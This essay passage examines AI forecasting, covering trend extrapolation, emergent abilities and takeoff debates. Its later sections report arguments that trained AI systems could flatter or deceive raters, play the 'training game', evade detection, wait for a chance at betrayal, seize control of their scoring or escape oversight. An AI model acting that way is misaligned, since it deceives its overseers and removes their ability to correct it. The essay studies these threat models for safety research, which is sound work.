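Later work found jumps that persist when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with two continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss in text prediction had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. Four models scoring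 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold, although the rise from 20% to 90% is plainly a jump.

Chance in training also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' results on addition problems fell into two separate groups, even on a continuous measure. If training succeeds in some runs and fails in others, a chart with one model of each size may show a sudden jump even though the probability of success rose gradually.

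Whether these abilities appear suddenly is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds under changes to the score, the prompt and the selection of test cases, and if researchers can identify a mechanism inside the model.

Attributing a sudden jump in a score to the scoring method helps a forecaster only if there is a smoother measure and a known way to convert it into the result that matters. Users usually need the whole answer to be right. A payroll program that gets nine out of ten digits right is useless, so its practical value can still appear suddenly even if its accuracy per digit improves gradually.

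### Which point on the line matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related objection to trend lines in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but they argue that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to an important event.

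Their example is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the next word about as well as an even guess among ten words. Researchers can forecast perplexity, but nobody could have said beforehand which perplexity would correspond to which level of chess skill. Nor can anyone say beforehand at what perplexity an AI system could kill everyone, so the two authors don't use these trends to predict when one could.

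Researchers studying emergent abilities could predict how the loss would fall as models grew, but they learned what loss a task required only after training a model that could do it. The gap between the score and what AI can do is smaller for a measure closer to real work, such as METR's time horizon, but it remains. A forecast that AI will complete month-long software tasks in a given year doesn't establish whether it could then run a company or a laboratory.

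The objection is weaker for events that resemble earlier ones. Once models have passed several programming tests of increasing difficulty, researchers can compare those results with an overall score and estimate where on the trend line models will pass the next one. They have no such results for an event with no precedent, so the line can't show whether the dangerous level is near or far away. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other arguments for the danger, as does anyone who is confident that present systems are far from it.

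### More code but few more releases

Scores can also overstate effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, was associated with the following changes.

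| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 |

Recorded coding activity thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A forecaster who measured output in lines of code would have greatly overestimated the effect.

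Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. In a simplified version with a single stage, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human review, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

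*Y* = (½ × *C*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge quality only indirectly. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, some of which may be valuable even though it never appears in an app store.

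Release counts can also overstate AI's effect. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, so at least part of the increase must have another cause.

Even the time saved on a single task is hard to measure. In a METR trial that Quartz (2026) describes, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers the new data unreliable, but thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did a year earlier.

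The 30% estimate therefore applies to tools that leave much of the reviewing to people, and it may not hold for later tools. In the single-stage example with unlimited code, output rises in proportion to the amount of review. If AI took over reviewing as well, releases could increase quickly after years of modest growth, and this would be hard to predict from the earlier release figures.

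## What happens to a trend when its causes change

A mechanism change is a change in what drives a trend, or in how those drivers act, after which past data no longer describe the process. AI systems taking over code review would be an example. A long record doesn't protect a forecaster against such a change. The world population record is among the longest that people have fitted trends to, and one forecast based on it failed completely.

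### A forecast of infinite population

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, and found that this formula matched them to within about 7%:

*N*(*t*) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

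Here *t* is the date in years. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit. The population doubles each time the time left before that date halves, so the doublings come faster and faster. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it stays finite at every date.

The exact day was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years. But the formula rested on a serious idea. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, as the damping term does in a logistic curve. The three researchers argued that people cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology and grows faster. Their equation for this is

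*N*′(*t*) = *a* × *N*(*t*)^(1 + 1/*k*),

where *a* is a constant and the data gave *k* = 0.99. Yearly growth is then almost proportional to the square of the population. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research assume a similar feedback.

The evidence looked strong because the pattern had lasted through several technological revolutions and the forecast extended a record of almost 2,000 years by only 4%. The researchers calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years. The table compares the formula with each year's mid-year population.

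| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula ÷ actual | Births per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.14 | 2.8 |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.63 | 2.3 |

The population figures for the two earlier years come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and those for the two later years come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024). The birth figures come from Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*.

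Fertility was the cause that changed. It rose to 5.1 births per woman in 1965 and then fell for decades. HuffPost Greece's *Doomsday* lists the reasons as urbanisation, education, better health and other social changes. Death rates also fell, but not enough to offset the fall in fertility. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and had dropped below 1% by 2020. Under the formula, the rate would have kept rising, to 3.8% in 2000 and 15.5% in 2020.

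The population itself took much longer to fall behind the formula. It grew faster than the formula in the 1960s and was about 11% ahead by 1975. From about then on it grew more slowly than the formula, but it took almost two more decades to lose its lead. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the population fell behind around 1993, 30 years after growth had peaked. Anyone who checked only the total would have seen the forecast confirmed for three decades after its cause had begun to weaken, while the growth rate and the birth rate showed the change much earlier.

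The 1960 article called for a mechanism to hold the population steady, which it said would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, though no single authority brought this about, and the fall proved the forecast wrong. The article can also be read as a conditional forecast, which says only what would happen if people kept having children as before.

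### Clock speeds and transistor counts

A change in causes can break one trend and leave a closely related one intact. Until the mid-2000s, making transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) smaller gave computer chips both more transistors and higher clock speeds (steps per second).

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could also run faster without overheating. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its electrical capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor *s*, capacitance also falls by *s*, and the transistor can switch *s* times as fast. Its power becomes

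(*C*/*s*) × (*V*/*s*)² × (*s* × *f*) = *C* × *V*² × *f* / *s*².

Since *s*² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling.

It ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors leak some current even when they are off, and the leakage rises steeply at lower voltages. With a constant voltage, the same calculation gives *s*² times as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds but could still make transistors smaller.

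| | Pentium 4 (2004) | Apple M4 (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.8 GHz | about 4.4 GHz | 1.2 times |
| Transistors | 125 million | 28 billion | 224 times |

Intel's first 8086 processor ran at 5 MHz in 1978, and clock speeds doubled about every 2.7 years from then until 2004. Another 20 years at that rate would have brought them to over 600 GHz. A forecaster in 2004 who extended the trends in transistors and clock speed would have been roughly right about transistors and wrong about clock speed by a factor of more than 100. The forecaster could not have predicted this difference from the two trends alone, because it came from the voltage, which neither chart showed.

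Chip designers used the extra transistors to build several processors into one chip. This helps only with work that can be divided up, which includes training a neural network. AI training compute could therefore keep growing fast long after clock speeds stalled.

### Airspeed records and the missing successor

Trends can also continue because one technology replaces another. The aircraft speed record, which Alexander used as an example of a trend that stopped, rose this way for decades. These are some of the records certified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale.

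| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine with propeller | 755 km/h |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 km/h |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 km/h |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet with afterburner | 3,530 km/h |

Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so the piston engine was close to its limit by 1939. Jets removed that limit, and afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, added more thrust. From 1939 to 1976 the airspeed record doubled about every 17 years. At that rate it would now be about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but the record the SR-71 set in 1976 still stands.

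Rocket engines could make aircraft fly faster. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air and its engine burned for only a minute or two, so it didn't qualify for the record and was no use for ordinary flying. Heating and fuel use also rise steeply with speed, and satellites and missiles took over much of the work governments had wanted very fast aircraft to do. A new technology can continue a trend only if it is possible to build and someone wants to pay for it.

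### How S-curves add up to steady growth

The airspeed record shows how a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential. Each technology improves at an increasing rate and then levels off, but by then the next has begun to contribute. Chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law similarly, as many separate techniques that each work for a while.

In the following hypothetical example, each technology multiplies performance by 4 over three years, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A new technology arrives every two years until the fifth year, and none arrive after that.

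| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Total growth | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.4 | | | × 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | × 2 | | | × 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | | × 2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | | × 2 | | × 2 | 11 |
| 5 | | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 2 | 23 |
| 6 | | | × 2 | × 2 | 45 |
| 7 | | | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | 64 |
| 8 | | | | none | 64 |

Performance doubles every year from year 2 to year 6. A forecaster who sees only the last column in year 6 sees a perfect exponential, although A and B are exhausted and C is past its fastest growth. Continued doubling depends on whether a technology D is on the way, and the forecaster can't tell this from the total.

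In this example, growth stays steady only if each new technology multiplies performance by about as much as the last one and arrives on time. Real technologies are less regular, so a trend is steadier when it depends on many small improvements than when it depends on a few large ones.

### From larger pretraining to reasoning training

Ge and colleagues apply this idea to AI. In addition to the single S-curve that later models soon overtook, they propose that capability is the product of two parts, the base model and reasoning. Developers improved the base model by training larger networks on more text. They improve reasoning by training a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Models trained this way began with OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024.

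Here the mechanism changed in the middle of a trend. In their account, base models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off because further scaling cost too much, while gains from reasoning kept overall capability growing. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured the two contributions separately. But their model does explain why a forecaster who correctly saw one driver weaken in 2024 could still have been wrong to predict a plateau. METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both grew faster after 2024 than before.

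They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection. Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate drops after each inflection. After the last, it levels off. This happens because the curves' growth rates add up, and each curve stops contributing once it passes its inflection. With four curves, the product's growth rate falls from 4 units to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

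This is different from the steady growth in the table above. In the theorem, all the parts grow from the beginning and nothing new arrives, so growth can only slow down. It therefore can't explain why AI progress sped up in 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data can, because it has a slightly different form:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Before reasoning training exists, the bracket equals 1 and has no effect. Afterwards, it grows along its own S-curve and multiplies the base model's capability. The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it supports the claim that growth ends without new technologies but doesn't describe how this model behaves before growth ends.

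The fitted model puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. A version with exponentials in place of the S-curves fits much worse, with a squared error of 2,875 against 204. But METR's simple exponential, which is a special case of that version with γ₂ set to zero, has an error of only 340. The high error must therefore come from how that version was fitted, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

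The forecast is hard to test. It stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, so earlier results barely help distinguish the two. In February, METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, well above what a seven-month doubling time implied, which counts against both. Since the summer, the best models have been beyond the range METR can measure reliably. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was in line with growth since 2024, but a slowdown that began in June might not be visible yet.

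Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will continue only if new breakthroughs as big as reasoning arrive, and they leave it to other researchers to judge whether to expect one. Whether growth needs breakthroughs depends on how many parts contribute to it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their two parts could be divided further, into data, network design, training algorithms and so on. If most progress comes from dozens of modest improvements, growth needs a steady supply of them and the computing power to use them. If it comes from two or three big ideas, a long wait for the next one would break the trend.

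### How often trends jump

A new technology can also make a trend jump upwards. AI Impacts searched history for such jumps and reported the results in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. For example, a record that had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly rose by 200 would count as a jump of 100 years.

AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one measure equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, for the speed of sending a message across the ocean. Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or less certain.

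About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. That share is more like an upper limit on how common such trends are, because the researchers looked for trends in which they or others suspected a jump. On average, they found about one large jump per thousand years of trend. That rate may be too low for the present, since some of the records reach back to antiquity, when hardly anyone worked on technology full time.

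Trend forecasts can fail even when sudden jumps are rare. Forecasts of world population, clock speeds and the airspeed record all failed because growth gradually slowed, without any jump. AI Impacts counted sudden changes in level, but a change in mechanism often alters only the slope. A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces and needs years of work to overtake it, so its arrival is more likely to change the slope than to cause a jump. In a forecast many years ahead, a change in slope can produce just as large an error.

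### Christiano and Yudkowsky on jumps

The rarity of jumps was central to a 2021 debate between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Much of the debate took place in written chats, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published along with a later discussion by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone has an extremely powerful AI system, someone will have a slightly weaker one that already has large effects. He considered big jumps rare, and rarer still in fields where a lot of money is at stake, because investors and engineers find the easy gains early. Still, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano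 On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a sudden transformation about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of a technology often gives well under 10% of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but not ones that flew at a fifth of its speed. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He accepted that one can nearly always find some measure on which progress was smooth, but he thought nobody can tell beforehand whether that measure will be the one that matters. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI system could bypass the economy altogether, because output is the sum of so many activities that no single invention moves it much.

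Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness, he argued, and will have made the easy improvements already. Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson. Human brains evolved for tasks like making stone tools and outwitting other people, but turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He concluded that some small change in design can open up many new abilities at once, and that AI researchers might come across a similar one.

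They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky regarded it as a break in the trend. Christiano compared it with a 2014 chart that showed Go programs improving by about 200 points a year on Elo, a rating system for players. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano began the conversation with an estimate of around five years ahead and, after some allowances, settled on about ten. By AI Impacts' standard, this is a real jump but far from a large one. Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had been working on Go, which fits his general view.

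The same explanation makes the two positions hard to test against each other. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky offered no near-term prediction on which they differed, and Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from earlier technologies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's evidence came from industries, where thousands of small improvements average out, and that AGI might be more like a single invention. Christiano replied that inventions start small and become more like industries as they grow important. He saw nuclear weapons as the most extreme exception, and even those had taken years of work and a noticeable share of American military spending.

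Progress since then has been closer to what Christiano described. Reasoning training, a new technique with large effects, steepened the trend in capability scores without an obvious break. But Yudkowsky had not predicted a break at this stage. His argument is about a threshold that AI has not yet reached, and both men would expect smooth progress below it. The historical record gives good reason to bet against a jump in any particular year, but it can't rule out a threshold in a technology that, if Yudkowsky is right, works differently from everything in the record.

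### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Some researchers think that scaling up today's language models will never produce AGI, and that AGI will require a new paradigm, meaning a fundamentally different approach. Many people conclude from this that AGI must be far off. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) disputes the conclusion but not the premise.

He dates modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, to 2017. He then uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next idea of similar importance. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years. For an idea as important as deep learning, it is 16 years. Gott's formula gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within a third of the time already passed, which is three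 years for an idea like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning.

Alexander adds that a new paradigm could catch up quickly. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building up computing power that companies now have. He also expects them to have candidate ideas ready and to try them once language models stop improving. He thinks the next paradigm will most likely start where the last one stopped and continue at the same rate, so extending the present trend remains the best forecast even if language models reach a limit.

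The modest part of this argument is sound. Someone who is sure that AGI needs a new idea can't conclude from that alone that it is decades away, and a 25% chance within a few years is too high to ignore. Reasoning training also spread through the industry within months, which supports the claim about catching up.

But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea as important as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as important as deep learning takes more than 48. Astral Codex Ten compares the early end of this range with the time believers in language models expect to need. A fair comparison would use their median and the formula's median of 9 or 16 years. The formula also estimates the wait for any idea of similar importance, which may not be the one AGI requires. If AGI needs two such ideas, or if the first one doesn't help, the wait is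 longer.

The list of past paradigms is another weak point. It has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning, followed by four landmarks in 14 years. Progress could have sped up, or recent steps could look more important now than they will in a few decades, which would make the waits between major ideas longer than the list suggests. Alexander argues that growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI itself, should bring the next idea sooner than Lindy's law implies, and he calls the law's estimate a useful upper bound. But the law doesn't account for causes, so its estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

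His claim that growth would resume where it stopped, and at the same speed, has the least support. Chip designers found a use for extra transistors when clock speeds stalled, but clock speeds never resumed their earlier growth. Aircraft designers already had the rocket engine, but after 50 years it still hasn't replaced the jet. AI companies have a stronger financial incentive to find a successor than aircraft makers did, which makes a long pause less likely but doesn't determine how fast the next approach would improve.

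## What researchers intend and what their current methods would produce

A new approach to AI could change what kind of system companies build as well as how fast AI improves. Method extrapolation excludes such changes by design. Among people who use it to predict what scaled-up training would produce, some expect very powerful systems to take control from their developers, while others expect them to keep behaving as well as current models mostly do.

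### Cotra's argument, premise by premise

Cotra built her 2022 argument around a hypothetical company that trains one large model to do research on an ordinary computer. The model learns to predict text and video, then to imitate how people use a computer, and then trains by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, games, business advice and much else. People judge the results or sometimes accept an automatic score. Developers already used all of these techniques in 2022, and Cotra thought a team with enough computing power and money could have started such a project immediately.

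She assumes that larger models and harder tasks would eventually let this training produce a system that can advance science on its own, with no new training strategy. She doesn't defend this premise in the essay. Her description of the method is broad enough to cover the reasoning training that developers introduced in 2024, which mostly relies on automatic checks. Someone who defines the method more narrowly would say that it has already changed.

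The racing premise is that the company keeps going until its models could defeat humanity if they tried. She uses this premise and the one about safety effort only as starting points, though she does say she is less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies will pause in time, because she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to push ahead. She thinks international coordination is possible but would take a lot of preparation.

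Cotra's premise about safety effort describes a company that looks for bad behaviour, changes the training to penalise it, and tests again on new cases. She expects this to work well against prejudiced speech, dangerous advice and deleted files, and so to produce a model fit to sell. The effort is basic because it covers only behaviour the company can recognise and test for.

Cotra then argues that takeover becomes likely. A model that can do AI research must know a great deal about how developers train models, including what human raters like and what they miss. In some training tasks, a false or flattering answer will score higher than an honest one because the raters are mistaken. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean producing whatever scores highest while appearing safe.

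A calculation shows why she expects training to favour it. Suppose that every answer the raters approve of scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and the raters wrongly prefer a false answer in 2% of cases. A model that always answers honestly averages 0.98, and a model that gives whatever the raters will approve of averages 1. With better raters who err in only 0.1% of cases, the honest average rises to 0.999. The honest model can at most tie, and only if the raters make no mistakes.

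A difference of 0.001 creates only weak pressure, so other features of training might decide the outcome. Some researchers suggested to Cotra that honesty could be the simpler strategy for a network to learn. Their arguments did not convince her, and she thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will produce a brilliant scientist but settle on a lower-scoring strategy.

She expects limited damage while people can check the model's work. The danger comes when the company puts hundreds of thousands of copies to work on research and people can no longer follow the details. They would then have to score the copies by broad results, such as profits, and the model would score higher by taking control of the scoring than by pleasing the people who do it. Control would also help a model with almost any other goal. If the company caught an attempt and penalised it, the penalty might mainly teach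 the model to wait for a better opportunity.

The calculation about raters is sound, but the inference from it to takeover is weaker, because training determines only how a model behaves on the cases that training covers. Several strategies can earn the same scores in training and lead to completely different behavior afterwards, so Cotra has to argue that most of them would lead a model to try to take control.

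### Nearcasting and the default outcome

Holden Karnofsky uses a related approach that he calls nearcasting. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he defines it as answering strategic questions about very powerful AI, assuming that such AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. He compares it to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up. Nearcasting holds more constant than method extrapolation does, because it also assumes that companies, governments and the field of safety research stay roughly as they are.

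This assumption makes a scenario easier to picture and criticise, and Karnofsky recommends asking afterwards how other possibilities would change the scenario. But the assumption suits only AI that arrives soon. When he wrote his essay, Karnofsky thought it could arrive within ten years.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, begin from the work that people will want AI to do. They consider systems that could carry out a scientific project on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. From there they argue in steps:

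- Nobody can specify such work action by action, so a system that succeeds must steer towards an outcome and find ways around unexpected obstacles.
- It must also learn new facts and skills as it goes, which may change how it behaves.
- Developers train systems by rewarding observed behaviour, and many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour.
- People would find it hard to supervise or contain such a system without making it useless.
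- A system with the wrong goals could then escape and cause a catastrophe.

They go further than Cotra and expect this outcome even if developers take significant countermeasures. They state their condition in the title. They say a safe system is possible in principle but unlikely with current methods, and they don't speculate about what fundamental advances might bring.

Barnett and Gillen invite readers who reject one step to treat the others as separate conditional claims. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has a 59% chance of being right (0.9^5). At 80% a step, the chance is 33%. Barnett and Gillen are fairly confident in most of their individual claims, but they think it likely that parts of the report contain mistakes, and plausible that these would change the conclusion dramatically.

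### Good intentions and changed methods

A developer's wish for an honest system affects the model only through the scores used to train it. Karnofsky gives the example of a company that trains a customer service system on customer satisfaction ratings. Customers give high ratings to correct answers when they know what is correct and to pleasant answers when they don't, though the company's purpose is the same in both cases. Scores also diverge further from the developer's purpose as tasks get harder to judge, so a method that works well today can fail on more advanced work even if no one's intentions get worse.

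The extrapolation doesn't settle what will happen either, because researchers' intentions affect which methods they use next. A company that notices flattery in its model can change the raters, the instructions, the tasks or the whole approach. Cotra describes two research directions that would fall outside the method she extrapolates. Developers could give feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its answers, or use AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. She wrote the essay partly to show why such research is needed.

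A published warning can therefore help prevent what it describes. Suppose companies have a 50% chance of taking only basic precautions, and that a takeover has a 60% chance if they do. This route contributes 30 percentage points to the probability of a takeover. If the warning persuades many of the companies to do more, and the chance that they take only basic precautions drops to 10%, the route contributes 6 points. The conditional forecast of 60% is still as accurate as before, but a fixed prediction of 30% for this route would be five times too high.

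This makes such warnings hard to judge afterwards. If no takeover happens, the warning may have worked or it may have been a false alarm. Researchers can test the conditional claim directly by training a model in the old way under controlled conditions and seeing whether the predicted behaviour appears. This is more informative than checking whether people changed course, since they may have done so for other reasons. Birth rates fell after the 1960 population forecast, for example, but causes unrelated to the article explain the fall.

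A reassuring forecast can also be self-defeating. If everyone is confident that companies will correct their methods in time, fewer people will press them to do it, and the correction becomes less likely. Forecasters who rely on people's response have to consider how the forecast will change that response.

### The argument from present good behaviour

The opposite extrapolation starts from the models people use now. Developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, and the models have mostly become better at doing what their developers want. They usually refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning they write out before answering seldom shows signs of scheming. People who find this reassuring expect the next models to behave similarly and expect current methods to deal with the remaining faults.

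Evan Hubinger of Anthropic worries about the future, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he says most current language models are fairly well aligned. He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, one of these models, over those of a typical person, though he thinks the comparison is close.

Karnofsky had anticipated a numerical version of the argument. In his scenario, companies penalise deceptive behaviour whenever they find it, and the rate of known incidents falls as models become more powerful. One character extrapolates this trend and concludes that a big enough model will essentially never cause an incident. Another replies that the models may be getting better at avoiding detection.

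The chart is consistent with both explanations, because it shows only the incidents that people detect. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur per million tasks and people detect half of them, so the chart shows 500. If the actual number stays the same but the detected share falls to 5%, the chart shows 50, which looks like a tenfold improvement. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need an independent estimate of the detection rate, for example from planting incidents and counting how many people detect.

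Karnofsky adds that a system's behaviour under supervision may not show how it would behave if it had power over its supervisors. He compares this to the problem King Lear faced in judging his daughters before he gave them his kingdom.

### Byrnes and others on why future systems may differ

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, accepts that present models' good behaviour is some evidence about those models, but not that it is much evidence about later ones. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he traces the good behaviour to text prediction, which makes a model produce what people would write in a similar situation. People who write something kind are usually not planning a betrayal, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

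He uses a rough guess about a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. The last column follows from his figures.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10^−50 | |
| After text prediction | 0.1% | 10^47 |
| After training on ratings | 1% | 10 |
| After training on automatic checks | 30% | 30 |

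Byrnes puts the share that comes from imitation at about 99%. His example gives 95% on a logarithmic scale, which still supports his point, but on an ordinary scale, training on automatic checks supplies 29 of the final 30 percentage points. Neither scale is the right one for judging how human-like a model's conduct will be. The example explains why one person can see a modern model as a slightly refined imitator and another can see it as the product of reinforcement learning.

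Byrnes's argument about selection doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose that before further training, 50% of a model's behaviour is reliably good, 5% is good only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 45% is openly bad. Training on human ratings removes the openly bad part. The reliable share rises to 91% and the unreliable share to 9%, but the ratio between them stays at ten to one because raters can't tell them apart. Byrnes expects training for success at difficult tasks to lower this ratio, since cheating often works. He bases this on theory and on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models, and he has no measurements of the ratio.

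Byrnes predicts that language models will gradually lose whatever made them safe. He expects the systems that eventually match human scientists to be of a different type, which would learn almost entirely from reinforcement and never imitate text. Such a system would treat human behaviour as information about the world, with no tendency to copy it. Developers would have to build concern for people into the reward, and nobody knows how to write that reward. Byrnes still considers the problem less hopeless than Yudkowsky does.

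In 2023, Thane Ruthenis had made a stronger claim. He argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that language models were safe at any size because they could not plan secretly towards distant goals. He thought this would also keep them from revolutionising science. Companies were trying to remove that limit, and he thought that doing so would also remove the safety. He worried most that a small change in design might be enough, so developers would keep trusting evidence from the earlier type of system.

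One commenter pointed out that AI systems no smarter than people could still transform research by working faster and more cheaply. Such systems might also be unable to plan without writing out their reasoning where people could read it. The commenter gave this about a 15% chance for systems able to automate research, and another commenter thought it much more likely. Ruthenis conceded that his title might be exaggerated but stood by most of his claim. Researchers can learn something about later models from careful experiments on current ones, even if they learn little from a chatbot being polite.

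Hubinger's own objection doesn't depend on a new type of system. He argues that people can still check what present models do, and that alignment becomes hard when they can't. At the beginning of 2024, he gave a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up text prediction would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. Because models then grew much larger without any sign of this, he lowered his estimate to between 1 and 5%.

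He had estimated a higher chance, 20 to 25%, of catastrophe from training models to pursue real-world results over long periods, such as running a business for profit. Such training directly rewards gathering resources and influence. When he wrote in late 2025, developers had done little of it, so he thought the good behaviour of existing models was only weak evidence against the prediction.

### What both sides assume about mechanism change

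These forecasts disagree about which causes will stay the same as AI improves.

| Argument | Assumed to stay the same | Assumed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Training method, basic precautions | Scale of training, people's ability to check results |
| Barnett and Gillen | Training on observed behaviour | Difficulty and novelty of the work |
| Present good behaviour will last | Influence of human text, people's ability to catch faults | Scale of training |
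| Byrnes | Lack of a way to build in concern for people | Source of the system's abilities |

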